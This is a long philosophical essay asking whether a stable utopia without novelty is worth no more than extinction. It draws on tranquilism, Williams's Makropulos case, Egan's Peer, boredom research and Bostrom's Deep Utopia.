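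This is close to what a defender of the planet wants. If the listeners in the concert hall are absorbed in the old music, their evening is no worse just because other people somewhere might be hearing something new.

But an empty world has no cravings either. Suppose a moment free of craving scores 0, and a moment with a craving of strength *c* scores −*c*. No world can then score above 0. A flawless utopia scores 0 for as long as it lasts, and so does an empty world. Gloor's definition covers only experiences, but he considers it a straightforward extension to count unconsciousness among the best states, on the grounds that nothing can be a problem if no one experiences it as one.

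On this scoring, the planet of old concerts does worse than an empty world. Its people are never poor or frightened, but they still grieve, and a grieving widow badly wants things to be different. Her bad week puts the total below 0, and everyone else's happiness can't raise it. Gloor accepts that in terms of well-being there is "a sense in which an empty world is better" than one with many happy beings and a few who suffer.

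He doesn't conclude that anyone should empty the world. He presents tranquilism as a view about the value of experiences, to be combined with other moral ideas, not as a complete theory of what matters. People also have goals, including goals about other people and the world, and achieving them may matter. He thinks these goals, or people's reasons to cooperate, can override the case for emptiness. They give less reason to create new people, whose goals don't exist yet, and he finds it plausible that creating happy beings is never intrinsically valuable. The inhabitants of a utopia could therefore object to a plan to kill them, but if they all decided to have no more children, the empty planet that followed would be no loss according to tranquilism alone.

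The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) introduces a family of views that reject any intrinsic positive value whose creation could by itself counterbalance suffering elsewhere. Its author's own version concerns welfare and focuses on experience, so it leaves less room for the outside goals that Gloor relies on. The same organisation's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) treats death as bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, but denies that the end of sentience is bad in itself.

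If tranquilism were the whole truth about value, all three comparisons with extinction would be true. A steady-state utopia would be worth no more than an empty world, and ending it would lose nothing. If it were flawless, it would also fall exactly as far short of the best future as extinction does, because neither would fall short at all. Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion for the opposite reason. His standard for a good future is so high that a world without novelty is almost as bad as an empty one, while the tranquilist standard is so low that an empty world meets it perfectly.

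### Giving each good moment a value of its own

Epicurus doesn't have to accept all of Gloor's view. *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hedonism inspired by Epicurus in which experiences are only more or less disturbed. But on Voorhoeve's reading, Epicurus believes that pleasure is always good in itself and that nothing can be good or bad without experience. An empty world contains no experience, so it contains nothing good, and a garden full of contented friends is better.

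Voorhoeve's Epicurus denies that a tranquil person gains anything by living longer. On this view, missing something is bad for a reasonable and well-informed adult only if it thwarts one of her desires. The sage wants to be tranquil tomorrow if she is alive, but she doesn't want to stay alive for the sake of being tranquil, so death thwarts none of her desires.

This doesn't yet make ending the planet harmless. Children who haven't become tranquil would lose the chance to, and Voorhoeve agrees that death can be bad for people in their position. Later generations matter too. A steady population of ten billion, with each person living about ninety years, would add up to more than a trillion lives over ten thousand years. Even if a life gains nothing after it is complete, each new life might still add something to the world. Getting from Doctrine 19 to the stopping claim also requires denying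 that new good lives add value.

A defender of stable flourishing can make a stronger case by rejecting Doctrine 19 and giving every good moment some positive value, while still limiting how good a single moment can be, as Doctrine 18 suggests. Suppose the limit for one person is *m* per year. Ten billion people living at the limit produce 10 billion × *m* every year, and the total grows for as long as they go on. An empty world produces 0, so the zero-value claim is false. Ending the planet would lose all the value still to come, so the stopping claim is also false. A changing world of the same size and duration can't exceed the limit either. A planet that reaches only nine tenths of the limit therefore has at least nine tenths of the value of the best such world, so the equal-loss claim is false too.

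Gloor's best argument against that positive value is that contented people don't notice anything missing. But a person in dreamless sleep doesn't feel that anything is missing either, and two friends laughing over dinner have something she doesn't, namely the dinner and each other's company. Gloor could reply that we rate the dinner more highly because we are thinking of what friendship means to people's goals. This seems less convincing for a baby enjoying a game of peekaboo, since the baby has hardly any goals. Gloor allows that a hedonist could accept much of his description of pleasure and craving and still rank happiness above unconsciousness, so the description doesn't settle the matter. Saying that the baby's delight is worth no more than a nap takes a further judgement, which most people would find very hard to make.

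The defender must give up some of Epicurus's calm about death. If a good year has value, more of life's rewards is better than less, as Bernard Williams replied to Epicurus's Roman follower Lucretius, and dying early is a loss. Voorhoeve warns that anyone who thinks this way will naturally long for a longer life and become anxious about losing it. That was a serious concern in the ancient world, where fewer than half of all people reached twenty, and those who did had about an 8 per cent chance of dying in the next five years. It is much less serious on a planet where nearly everybody can expect to live to ninety, because people there can value another good year without constantly worrying about losing it.

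## Elina Makropulos, aged 342, and the boredom of an endless life

Bernard Williams argued in his essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an early death is a loss, but that it is a good thing nobody lives for ever. His example is Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a 1922 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček later turned into an opera.

Elina Makropulos is the daughter of a court physician to a sixteenth-century emperor. Her father tests an elixir of life on her, and she stays the same age for three hundred years. She uses a series of names, all with the initials EM, and becomes a celebrated singer. By the time of the play, nothing gives her any joy. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." She could take the elixir again and live another three centuries, but she refuses it and dies. A young woman then destroys the formula while some older men protest.

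Williams gives Elina's age as 342, which is 42 plus the three hundred years. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, report that she is 337 in the play and that Williams himself was 42 when he gave the lecture.

If one person's life can go on too long, perhaps a civilisation's history can too. Elina's refusal resembles the stopping claim applied to a single life, in that after enough time she loses nothing by ending it. But Williams doesn't suggest that her early years were worthless, so her case doesn't support the zero-value claim even for one person.

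### How a person runs out of reasons to live

Someone who is thinking of suicide may still want painkillers in case he goes on living. Williams calls this a conditional desire, because it depends on his being alive. Wanting food and shelter is usually conditional too. A categorical desire, such as wanting to see a daughter grow up or to finish a novel, gives a person a reason to be alive. Most people have a network of these desires and never ask whether their lives have a point. Williams doubts that a bare desire to stay alive would be enough to answer someone who seriously asks, because that person would need to want something else as well.

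This was also his answer to the Epicureans. Death is bad for people because it prevents them from getting what they categorically want. But if categorical desires are what make life worth continuing, a life that outlasts them has nothing to keep it going. His argument against immortality runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has reason to go on living only while she has categorical desires.
2. If her character stays the same, only certain things can appeal to her, and in an endless life she will eventually exhaust them.
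3. If her character changes enough for quite different things to appeal to her, the later person's life no longer answers the hopes she has now.
4. So she has no reason to want an endless life.

Premise 3 would be too strong if it covered every change of interests. People often outgrow their childhood ambitions, and the philosopher Aaron Smuts objected that an immortal could do the same, with new desires gradually replacing old ones. In *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, Gorman thinks Williams could accept this. Williams allowed that someone might recover an interest in a strange future self if she could see the series of changes leading to it.

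On Gorman's reading, character matters because it limits which interests a person can acquire. A person can take up Japanese, tennis or oil painting but may not be able to care about any of them. A hobby chosen merely to keep boredom away wouldn't help, because it would feel alien to her and wouldn't give her a reason to live. Gorman thinks Williams therefore needs to claim only that each person can take a genuine interest in a finite number of pursuits, even if the world contains infinitely many.

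Williams claims that a person who lived forever would eventually run out of new things to care about. This is a stronger claim than that she can care about only a few new things at any given time. Each new pursuit changes her and may lead her to others that would have left her cold before, so the series could be endless even if she has few options at each point. Williams's main evidence that it would end is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play.

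Williams argues that more variety would not help Elina, in a short passage that Behrendt (2022) highlights in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*. Williams asks how her character could stay fixed through an endless series of very different experiences, and answers that they would have to happen to her without really affecting her. She would end up just as withdrawn as if everything had repeated.

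Behrendt thinks people who live a long time face a separate danger, which is that they may withdraw from a world that is losing the things they care about. Older people often complain about neighbourhood shops closing or traditional crafts declining, and Behrendt thinks these complaints deserve more respect than they get. Unlike Elina, who withdraws because she no longer cares about anything, Behrendt's curmudgeon withdraws because she still cares about what is disappearing. A future of constant discovery and creation could be harder for her to live in than the planet of old concerts, where the quartets she loved as a girl would still be played in her 900th year.

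### Why a cure for boredom might not help

Williams thought that removing Elina's boredom would only impoverish her awareness. He described boredom as a reaction "almost perceptual in character to the poverty of one's relation to the environment". Elina has correctly noticed that nothing around her can engage her any longer. A pill that relieved her boredom would stop her from noticing this, but nothing around her would be any more able to engage her.

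Boredom, like perception, can be mistaken. A mathematician who has worked for seven hours may feel that mathematics has nothing left to offer her, but feel differently the next morning. Gorman calls this fleeting boredom. Boredom is insurmountable when a person has really used up every way she has of engaging with something. If Williams is right about Elina, she is insurmountably bored with everything.

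Williams describes how Elina relates to her surroundings, which doesn't imply that the surroundings are poor. A sixteen-year-old boy hearing her sing for the first time may be enthralled, and he sees his situation as accurately as she sees hers.

The comparison with perception also doesn't show that she should refuse the pill. A patient with an incurable illness may reasonably prefer comfort to a vivid awareness of what is wrong. If the pill let Elina enjoy her evenings again, she would understand her situation less well, but that alone doesn't show that those evenings wouldn't be worth having.

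### Whether endless research would be enough

Some philosophers have imagined filling eternity with intense intellectual enquiry. The idea is attractive because enquiry is worth doing for its own sake and keeps raising new questions. Enquiry can also absorb people so completely that they forget themselves, which seems to rule out boredom.

Williams thought this last advantage was also a problem. If an enquirer loses herself in her work for ever, it is unclear in what sense *she* gets the future she hoped for. A scholar who loves research today loves it as a particular person with other things in her life. He thought it unreasonable to suppose that research would be as fulfilling for her if it were all she could ever do or imagine doing, even if the truths she studied were timeless.

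This counts against endless discovery as well as endless repetition. Even if the supply of theorems never ran out, an immortal mathematician might stop caring about them. Shelly Kagan, whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote, imagines someone who has done mathematics for up to a million years, comes across a problem he has never solved, and thinks "so what?". If Williams is right about Elina, new discoveries wouldn't have saved her from boredom, which makes her an awkward example for anyone who says that a good future needs unending novelty.

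But his reply is most convincing about a person who only does research. An immortal could also bring up children, sail, and play the cello, and come back to mathematics after a century away. Kagan accepts that people would need to spread their activities out but still expects them to get bored. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin ask why the joy of mathematics should disappear under those conditions if the pleasures of food and music don't.

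### Pleasures that people can repeat

John Martin Fischer has argued since 1994 that some pleasures exhaust themselves and others are repeatable. Someone who runs a marathon only to prove he can has no reason to run another. But Fischer thinks people could go on wanting good food, music and sex for ever if they spaced them out. He doesn't claim that such pleasures are all there is to a good life. He imagines an immortal who has good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month, and finds it implausible that this person would have no reason to prefer living to dying.

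In support, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved drinking water after sixty-two years. But wanting water when one is thirsty is a conditional desire, and hardly anyone stays alive in order to drink more water. Music is a better example, because looking forward to a concert can help give a person a reason to live. According to Larry Temkin, whom Gorman cites, the philosopher Derek Parfit said he never tired of hearing *The Marriage of Figaro* or *Tristan and Isolde*. Both operas were already old when Parfit was born, so the planet could offer this pleasure too. But Parfit had only one ordinary lifetime to listen to them, so his experience doesn't show whether the pleasure would last through an endless life.

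Gorman objects that boredom is a response to a lack of interest, and pleasure alone doesn't supply interest. On this account, a person stays interested in something only while it gives her new material to think about, assess or deal with. The account also answers a puzzle that Chappell raised in *Infinity Goes Up on Trial* (2009). Two climbs of the same mountain, like the games of Yudkowsky's chess program, count as repetition or not depending on how we describe them. Defining the repetition that matters as whatever justifies boredom still leaves us to explain what justifies boredom. For Gorman, a second climb is a repeat for a particular climber if she has already used up everything it offers her to engage with.

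Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think it is a mistake to treat valuable things as supplies of fresh insight. They imagine someone who says he has had many friends, has got all he can out of them, and would now like something new. He seems to have misunderstood why friends are valuable. The same objection works against Yudkowsky's test, by which an activity becomes old once it yields no more insights.

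They are probably right that the value of a friendship doesn't run out in this way. But a person can recognise that something is valuable without being able to care about it. Elina might agree that friendship is good and still feel nothing for her friends. Whether repeatable goods can hold someone's interest for a million years is a psychological question, and we can't answer it because nobody has lived that long.

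### An immortal's library

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that people who agree with Williams picture human projects as the books in a large but finite library, which an immortal would eventually finish reading. They answer that new projects keep appearing. Writers produce new novels, and new diseases need cures. Physics might one day be complete, but people could still apply it to economic and environmental problems.

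This reply works well for immortals in a changing world, but much less well for those in a steady-state utopia, where there are no diseases left to cure and no new kinds of novel. They would have to rely on repeatable pleasures, new friends, and old books, which often mean more to a reader who has lived a bit longer.

Gorman replies that even a growing library doesn't help a person who can care about only some of its books. She needs a book that is endlessly long and stays interesting. Gorman thinks a few desires may be like this. A painter who wants to paint her best picture so far can satisfy that desire and immediately have it again. Someone who wants to do one good deed every day will never run out of deeds to do, because other people's needs keep changing.

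Both of these desires could survive on the planet. A painter there can surpass her own earlier work without surpassing the old masters, and there will always be somebody who needs comforting. The painter's desire is less likely to last through an endless life. If there is a limit to how good her pictures can get, she can keep improving forever only by smaller and smaller amounts, and eventually she may not be able to see the difference.

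### Desires that come back to life

Jeremy Wisnewski agreed that immortals might exhaust all their categorical desires, but he thought some of these desires could revive. In his main example, an immortal wants to become the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. After nearly a million years he succeeds and becomes profoundly bored. A few hundred years later somebody invents a new instrument, and he has something to live for again.

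Burley (2008), in *Immortality and boredom*, objects that the musician isn't entitled to much satisfaction, because an immortal has an overwhelming advantage over rivals who will die. Burley compares the musician to Gulliver winning a race against the tiny Lilliputians at a brisk walk. This is a fair objection to the desire to be the best. But Burley grants that mastering an instrument can be satisfying for its own sake, and the objection doesn't apply to an immortal who wants only that.

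Gorman's objection is more damaging. A trumpet with a slightly longer bell probably wouldn't interest someone who had already mastered the trumpet, so the musician needs an endless supply of instruments that differ in interesting ways, and a society that keeps inventing them. On the planet of old concerts, Wisnewski's musician would learn the last instrument and then wait forever for a new one, while Fischer's music lover could be happy for as long as she enjoyed the old operas. So the two best-known solutions to an immortal's boredom have opposite implications for whether she needs a changing world.

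Forgetting could revive a desire even if nothing new were invented. Gorman sees no reason why someone shouldn't take up the piano again after a break of a thousand years. But a thoughtful immortal would realise that she had probably learnt it before, perhaps many times, and had probably lost interest every time. Some people would find this thought crushing and others wouldn't mind.

A revived desire helps only if the boredom in between is bearable. Hunter Steele argued in 1976 that people ask only that boredom not take up too large a share of their lives, and that they should ask no more of eternity. Burley calls this incoherent, on the grounds that percentages don't apply to infinite durations. But they can apply in the long run. If someone is bored every tenth day, the proportion of bored days stays close to 10 per cent however long she lives. Burley is right, though, that a percentage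 doesn't limit how long a single bout of boredom can last. Even a million years of it would be a negligible share of an endless life, so an immortal would also want a limit on the length of each bout.

### Whether to drink the elixir

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin find it remarkably pessimistic to think that anyone in Elina's position would lose all interest in life after little more than three hundred years. They quote the philosopher Connie Rosati, who points out that some people seem to find almost everything interesting and others are easily contented with what looks like very little. She concludes that an extended life would be bad only for people in impoverished circumstances or people with narrow interests who get bored easily. On this view, Elina's boredom is particular to her and can't be generalized to all human beings.

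Gorman agrees that boredom isn't inevitable but is more cautious, arguing that although some people might enjoy living for ever, nobody has good reason to expect to be one of them. The only way to find out whether a desire will last for ten thousand years is to live that long, and enjoying the first seventy years is weak evidence that it will.

Gorman describes the bet as a choice between an ordinary life, worth 100, and an immortal life that is infinitely good if the person stays engaged and infinitely bad if she becomes incurably bored. If both outcomes are possible, the expected value of drinking the elixir is undefined, because it is the sum of a positive and a negative infinity. Standard decision theory therefore can't rank the two options, and Gorman recommends great caution.

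That seems right if the choice is irrevocable. But Elina's elixir wears off after three hundred years, and she is free to refuse the next dose. Each dose risks at most a few bad centuries, a finite loss she can weigh against a finite gain. An optimist could reasonably drink one dose, then decide whether to take another.

Argument alone seems unlikely to settle the more general dispute. Burley (2009), in *Immortality and Meaning*, examines Chappell's disagreement with Williams and proposes that neither has firm grounds for their claims. In his earlier paper, Burley cites Adrian Moore's suggestion that temperament divides people on this question. This is a problem for any theory of the best future based on Elina, because the theory would rest on a guess about how people would feel in circumstances no one has experienced.

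### A society of the undying

Williams briefly considered what would happen if everyone were like Elina. He accepted that she would no longer have to hide her condition from the people close to her, but he thought it an empty hope that her boredom would also go away. He said the result would be "a world of Bourbons, learning nothing and forgetting nothing", and he wasn't sure how much could happen in it. The phrase refers to the French royal family, who supposedly returned to power after Napoleon with all their old grudges and no new ideas.

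This bleak picture is the closest he comes to discussing a static civilisation. But he assumes that everyone in it is already as weary as Elina. People with no interest in anything wouldn't cheer one another up, but people who kept surprising one another might never lose interest in the first place.

Stephen Cave argues that time would lose its value if people had an infinite amount of it, so they couldn't decide rationally how to spend it, and a civilisation of "ditherers" would be a disaster. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that this could apply only to people who can't die at all. People who are merely immune to ageing and disease could still die in an accident. They cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that such people would live for 5,775 years on average. Even someone who couldn't die would have reason to do some things promptly, such as watching their baby's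 first steps, which happen only once.

Suppose that ten billion people never age, that each has the same small chance of a fatal accident every year, and that births exactly replace deaths. On Austad's figure, about 1.7 million babies would be born each year, compared with about 111 million if people lived to ninety. About 94 per cent of the population would be older than 342 (*e* raised to the power −342/5,775). If everyone became like Elina by her age, nearly the whole society would be incurably bored, and it wouldn't be a utopia. If Rosati is right that whether endless life becomes boring depends on the person, the society could still be happy, particularly if people were free to end their lives when they had had enough.

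### When everyone is a newcomer

Elina is bored because she has gone through everything that could matter to her. On the planet of old concerts, ten thousand years span about 111 successive ninety-year lives, but each person remembers only her own. A girl learning the violin there may badly want to play the great quartets. This is a perfectly good categorical desire, even though millions of people have had it before her and many have satisfied it.

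So nobody on the planet has to be bored, even though nothing new happens there. Williams's argument doesn't apply to such a world, because every step of it is about what a particular person can keep wanting. If anything, it supports a world like this one, where people die before they grow tired of being themselves and others take their place.

The end of discovery would be a real misfortune for someone whose strongest desire is to find out something no one has ever known. Such a person can't satisfy that desire on the planet and may have little else to live for. If most people were like this, the planet wouldn't be full of excellent lives. But people's ambitions depend a good deal on where they grow up, and even now most people don't live mainly for the hope of an original discovery. A few people frustrated in this way would make the planet somewhat worse, but not worthless.

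Humanity as a whole can run out of long projects, such as completing physics, so a critic might compare it to a very old person. But finishing physics would deprive humanity of reasons to continue only if the people alive at the time had no other reasons, and the violinist and her friends have plenty. Libraries may preserve ten thousand years of the planet's history, but keeping those records doesn't make anyone tired of what they contain.

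Someone who read that whole history might well find it tedious. When we imagine the planet from outside, we are in much the same position, and we may mistake our own boredom for a fault in the lives of the people there. Like Elina, and unlike those people, the reader is one mind meeting the same things again and again.

A critic who still thinks the planet has gone wrong must therefore say that a history without discoveries is worse even if no one who lives during it is bored or misses anything. People do sometimes value things in this impersonal way, as when they regret the extinction of a beetle that no one had ever seen. But Elina's boredom is not evidence that novelty has this impersonal value, because the problem with her life was that it was bad for her.

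## Peer's table legs: happy minds that can no longer be bored

Elina Makropulos could find nothing left to care about and chose to die. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), has made sure this will never happen to him. He is a digital copy of a human being and expects to live for ever inside a computer. At random intervals his exoself, a program that rewrites his tastes, gives him a new vocation and makes him love it.

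At the moment Peer loves carving table legs. He has made 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before this he read all the higher mathematics in the library and proved several important results in group theory, which the other mathematicians in his world will never hear about. Before that he wrote over three hundred comic operas and staged most of them with puppets as both performers and audience. Earlier still he spent sixty-seven years studying the brain, until he was satisfied that he understood consciousness. Each of these pursuits absorbed him completely at the time.

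The players of the endless video game lacked boredom, whereas Peer's exoself can make him enjoy anything. If his happiness is enough to make his days good, a steady-state utopia could easily stay good for ever, because its people could adjust themselves to enjoy whatever was left. If it isn't enough, a defender of stable flourishing has to show more than that nobody is bored.

### A worthy use of a mind

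Egan was Yudkowsky's favourite science fiction author and *Permutation City* his favourite of Egan's early books, but Yudkowsky calls this passage utterly horrifying in his 2008 essay *Complex Novelty*. He could see himself carving one table leg if he could learn something non-obvious from it. But Peer learns nothing from the latest leg that he didn't learn from the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little "is scarcely experiencing time". In Yudkowsky's view, Peer might as well take up tic-tac-toe, or lie on a pillow as a limbless blob having fantastic orgasms, if he is going to rewrite his tastes anyway.

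Yudkowsky also jokes that Peer could solve his problem by becoming stupid enough to find every table leg a new and exciting challenge. He answers that a duller mind can enjoy a smaller range of things. But a sufficiently forgetful Peer would learn something from every leg, and hardly anyone would think his life had improved. So Peer's trouble can't only be a lack of learning. Part of the objection must be that table legs are too small a thing to fill a mind like his, however much they teach him.

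Some of Yudkowsky's readers saw nothing wrong with Peer's life. One found it "totally acceptable" and possibly delightful, and worried only that a contented carver does nothing to protect himself from danger. Another was less horrified by carving table legs for eternity than by proving theorems that didn't make his life any easier. A third knew a mathematics professor who had made a great many archery bows and apparently still enjoyed it. Another asked whether Yudkowsky wouldn't go on to make four legs so that he could have a table. Another pointed out that a craftsman can pursue perfection forever, since even after making a perfect leg he would have to show that he could do it again.

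The bow-maker and the perfectionist aren't much like Peer. Their interest depends on what they are making, and they would presumably stop if every bow came out identical and took no effort. Peer's exoself could keep him just as happy making those bows.

Several readers also thought Yudkowsky had misread the story. He takes Peer to have turned to table legs after using up everything better, but the exoself chooses Peer's interests at random, so table legs followed group theory by chance. A reader who called himself Peer explained why the choice is random. In his account, the character believes an experience is worthless if anyone has had exactly the same one before, so with endless time ahead, he tries to cover the whole range of possible enjoyments, including table legs.

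If that is right, Peer accepts the premise that repeats add no value, and carving is how he lives by it. No two moments in the workshop are exactly alike, so none is a repeat unless his critics count moments of the same kind as repeats, as they have to on the planet of old concerts. The reader with Peer's name rejected the premise altogether, because he thought a pleasure or a pain was still real the second time.

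### What boredom does

Most people would have got bored and put down the chisel long ago. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) propose that boredom is a signal that exploring elsewhere has become worth more than carrying on. The opportunity cost of carrying on is whatever someone gives up by not doing something else. On their account, an activity's worth is the reward it is expected to bring plus the value of information, which is how much its lessons are likely to improve later choices.

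One of their examples has two options. The first always yields 1. The second starts at 0 and then rises or falls by 1 in every period, with equal probability. Its expected payoff stays at 0, so trying it once loses 1 on average. But the longer the agent ignores it, the further its payoff may have moved from 0. After two periods there is a 1/4 chance that it has reached 2, which is 1 more than the steady option. A try therefore improves each later period by at least 1/4 on average, and is worth making if more than four periods remain. After a hundred periods the average improvement is at least 3.5, so a try should make up for its expected loss in the next period. The steady option is as good as before, and trying the other has become more valuable only because the agent is less certain what it yields.

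The theory draws on three experiments by Geana and colleagues. In the first, people had to predict a series of numbers. In one version, the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so people could learn to guess better. In another, all numbers from 0 to 100 were equally likely, so there was nothing to learn. In a third version, the experimenters gave away each answer beforehand. The less people were learning, the more bored they said they were. The second experiment let people switch between versions. They spent most of their time on the version they could learn from, although the version that gave away the answers paid better.

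In the third experiment, people played a gambling game knowing which task would come next. Those who expected a more interesting task found the game more boring, even though they couldn't leave it early. Boredom therefore seems to depend on what else a person has in mind, as well as on the task itself. It also depends on the task's purpose. Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Westgate and Wilson in which a dull task became less boring when good performance earned money for charity.

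An obvious weakness of the evidence is that it relies on people's reports of how they feel. In one study, a task meant to bore people made them report more fatigue than a task meant to tire them, which is hard to explain with the theory.

### When there is nothing left to find

Suppose a person knows every option she will ever have, and none of them will change. The value of further information about them is then zero. If she still felt an urge to explore, it would be a false alarm, and she would lose no information if a treatment removed it.

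Few people in a steady-state utopia would be in that position. A twelve-year-old girl on the planet of old concerts still has nearly everything to discover for herself, and boredom helps her find out that she prefers the cello to the violin. Her surroundings also keep changing in small ways. Friends grow up, choirs improve, and a café she gave up on may have a new cook. So the treatment would be harmless only for someone who had nothing left to learn about a world that had stopped changing.

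Even she would need part of the signal that boredom provides, because on this account people also get bored when they already know of something more rewarding to do. Someone who sat through a dull lecture without wishing to be at the concert next door would have lost a useful signal.

Peer's exoself changes what he finds rewarding rather than switching off his boredom, so carving really is the best option by his own standards. His capacity for boredom could work perfectly and still not bother him. The theory gives no grounds for calling this a mistake, because it takes a person's goals as an input. Agrawal and colleagues note that models of this kind usually treat what is rewarding as up to the agent, and don't explain where that comes from.

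If boredom is closer to a perception of how little one's surroundings offer, as Williams believed, then removing it would hide a real lack. The gambling experiment counts slightly against him, because the same game became more boring when only the task after it changed. But the two views differ most over a person like Elina, who has nothing better waiting for her. Her boredom is useless as a prompt to look elsewhere, but Williams would say she is still right to be bored. Number-guessing experiments can't settle this, because they measure when people feel bored, not whether the feeling can be right about anything.

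### A bored person and a boring life

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in a "solved world". He supposes that humanity has safely developed superintelligent machines and reached technological maturity, his term for having nearly all the productive power and control over nature that is possible. Practical purposes no longer require human effort. Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains in his review of the book that even self-improvement is redundant, because tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept and machines could write new skills straight into their brains.

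People in this world can also edit their own minds, so they can easily cure boredom. The Independent quotes a line from the book about the worry that people will either end up bored out of their minds or become "pleasure blobs", passive and artificially content. Bostrom uses Peer, who isn't at all bored but leads an extremely boring life, to show that removing the feeling of boredom doesn't make a life interesting.

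Such a life lacks interestingness, the quality of deserving attention. One explanation Bostrom considers for why people value interestingness is evolutionary, similar to Yudkowsky's account of boredom. This explanation leaves open what makes a life interesting.

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes that data are interesting to an observer while she is learning to predict or compress them better. He measures their interestingness by the steepness of her learning curve, so a sonata can interest a student and bore her teacher. Feeling fascinated is not enough on this account. If the latest leg adds nothing to Peer's understanding of table legs, it isn't interesting to him in Schmidhuber's sense, however fascinated he feels.

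Babies would score highest on any measure based on how fast someone is learning. Bostrom's book takes the form of lectures to students, and in a passage that Scott Alexander's *Book Review* quotes, the lecturer admits that he probably can't offer them as much interestingness as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. He hopes the greater sophistication of their adult lives makes up for it. For most people, it surely does. If learning speed were the main thing that made life good, nearly everyone's best years would be over before they started school.

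Bostrom also describes a more objective kind of interestingness, which depends on the importance of what there is to discover. He expects it to peak around the development of machine superintelligence, stay very high for perhaps a decade, and then fall well below its level in even the more stagnant periods of human history. The planet of old concerts would do terribly on this measure, but it would do quite well on Schmidhuber's because its children have as much to learn as children anywhere.

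### Tea, sport and the value of being interesting

Bostrom is optimistic about solved worlds despite this forecast, because he thinks other values could make up for the shortage. In another passage that Alexander quotes, he grants that a few decades of study might permanently exhaust what someone can get out of Shakespeare. He finds tea more renewable, and suggests that the 162,330th cup, on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier. That number is one more than the number of Peer's table legs, and it works out at just over two cups a day. Most of us would be happy to drink that much, probably because tea leaves the rest of the day free. If the tea drinker did nothing else for two hundred years, she would seem as odd as Peer.

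Bostrom also doesn't think stagnation would have to be monotonous. He compares it to a living kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns within fixed rules. His utopians could also have intense pleasure, extraordinary beauty, and difficult tasks machines designed to challenge them. Arena Magazine's *a solved world* lists interestingness as only one of several answers he tries out, alongside honouring tradition, pursuing the good, seeking enchantment, and receiving a purpose from a friend who needs you in particular to do something.

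Hammerton complains that Bostrom suggests rich experiences may compensate for a lack of interestingness but never explains how to weigh different sources of value against each other. The complaint is fair, and it matters for the comparison with extinction. Bostrom suspects that fulfilment may have a limit while interestingness does not. If so, a civilisation that stopped producing interesting things could end up so much worse than one that continued that the equal-loss claim would be true, even if its people were as fulfilled as they could be. But if interesting things run out for everyone, as Bostrom's forecast suggests, there would be no better civilisation to compare it with.

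Alexander doubts that some of the substitutes would survive in a solved world. Sport is one of Bostrom's favourites, because people can enjoy a contest that serves no practical purpose. Alexander asks what would happen to weightlifting if a computer could read someone's genes and training plan and predict exactly how much she could lift in two years. The result would depend on who missed the fewest training sessions. A team game would do better, because a gust of wind can still send the ball the wrong way. His example fits the theory of boredom, since a match gives no new information if everyone already knows the result. It is weaker as an argument against the planet, because people there have finished physics but still don't know who will win a match.

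Alexander also regrets that Bostrom wrote no story set in his utopia. After finishing the book, he isn't sure he could write one himself about lives that readers would recognise from outside as happy and meaningful. Trying to write such a story is a reasonable test of whether we can picture that world. But stories need trouble, and a very good evening with old friends, at which nothing goes wrong, would make a poor plot.

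### Proposals to abolish boredom

The British philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s that biotechnology should eventually abolish suffering in all sentient life, including boredom. He proposes gradients of well-being instead of constant, equal bliss for everyone, so that a worse option would feel less wonderful than a better one without feeling bad. This would preserve most of what boredom is useful for. A musician could still tell, without being miserable, that she had practised one piece for long enough, because the next one would attract her more.

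*Utopic Nightmares*, a post on a forum where people discuss Yudkowsky's ideas, accepts that boredom has been useful, especially to science. But its author thinks that once new technology no longer improves people's lives enough to justify the discomfort of boredom, people could edit it out, or control when and how they feel it. The author compares this to the way people already avoid company that makes them angry.

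One reader of the post replied that a steady-state utopia is only an extended version of dying out. Asked why that was objectively so, the reader said it was a value judgement. Creativity was one of their terminal values, so existing in a steady state was "morally equivalent to death". This is almost exactly the zero-value claim. The reader added that they would rather die than take a drug that made them infinitely happy for ever.

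That may well be true, and people are entitled to refuse such a drug. But a preference about one's own life is a poor guide to the worth of someone else's. A monk might prefer death to life as a stockbroker, but that wouldn't make stockbrokers' lives worthless. The reader also moves quickly from steady states to drugs that cut people off from reality. People can live in a steady state without losing touch with reality, as they do on the planet of old concerts.

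The model of a mind as a climber looking for higher ground comes from a post answering this proposal. In the discussion that followed, the original proposer suggested that a sufficiently advanced civilisation would understand its emotions well enough to know when it was stuck on a minor peak. A critic objected that the only way to find out is to walk a good distance away and look. The proposer then argued instead that people who completely control their own feelings don't need to search for the highest ground, because they can raise the ground they are standing on.

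### What Peer's happiness is evidence of

Peer's exoself raises the ground for him, but this has a drawback he doesn't feel. Enjoyment is ordinarily some evidence that an activity is worth doing. If a woman has played the cello for forty years and still loves it, the cello is probably worth loving, since she would have dropped a worse pastime. Peer's delight in table legs isn't evidence that they are worth his time, because he would have been equally delighted with tic-tac-toe.

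Peer's constant happiness is no guide to how well his life is going, but people also want happiness for its own sake, so his enjoyment may still be good. Suppose someone switched him off painlessly, halfway through a leg, and put nothing in his place. If his repetitive days were worth no more than nothing, no good would have been lost. One of Yudkowsky's readers did think that a mind with no further effect on the outside world was no better off than a dead one. But most people would probably hesitate to switch Peer off, and that counts against the claim that his days are worth nothing, even though he is close to the hardest case for a defender of stasis.

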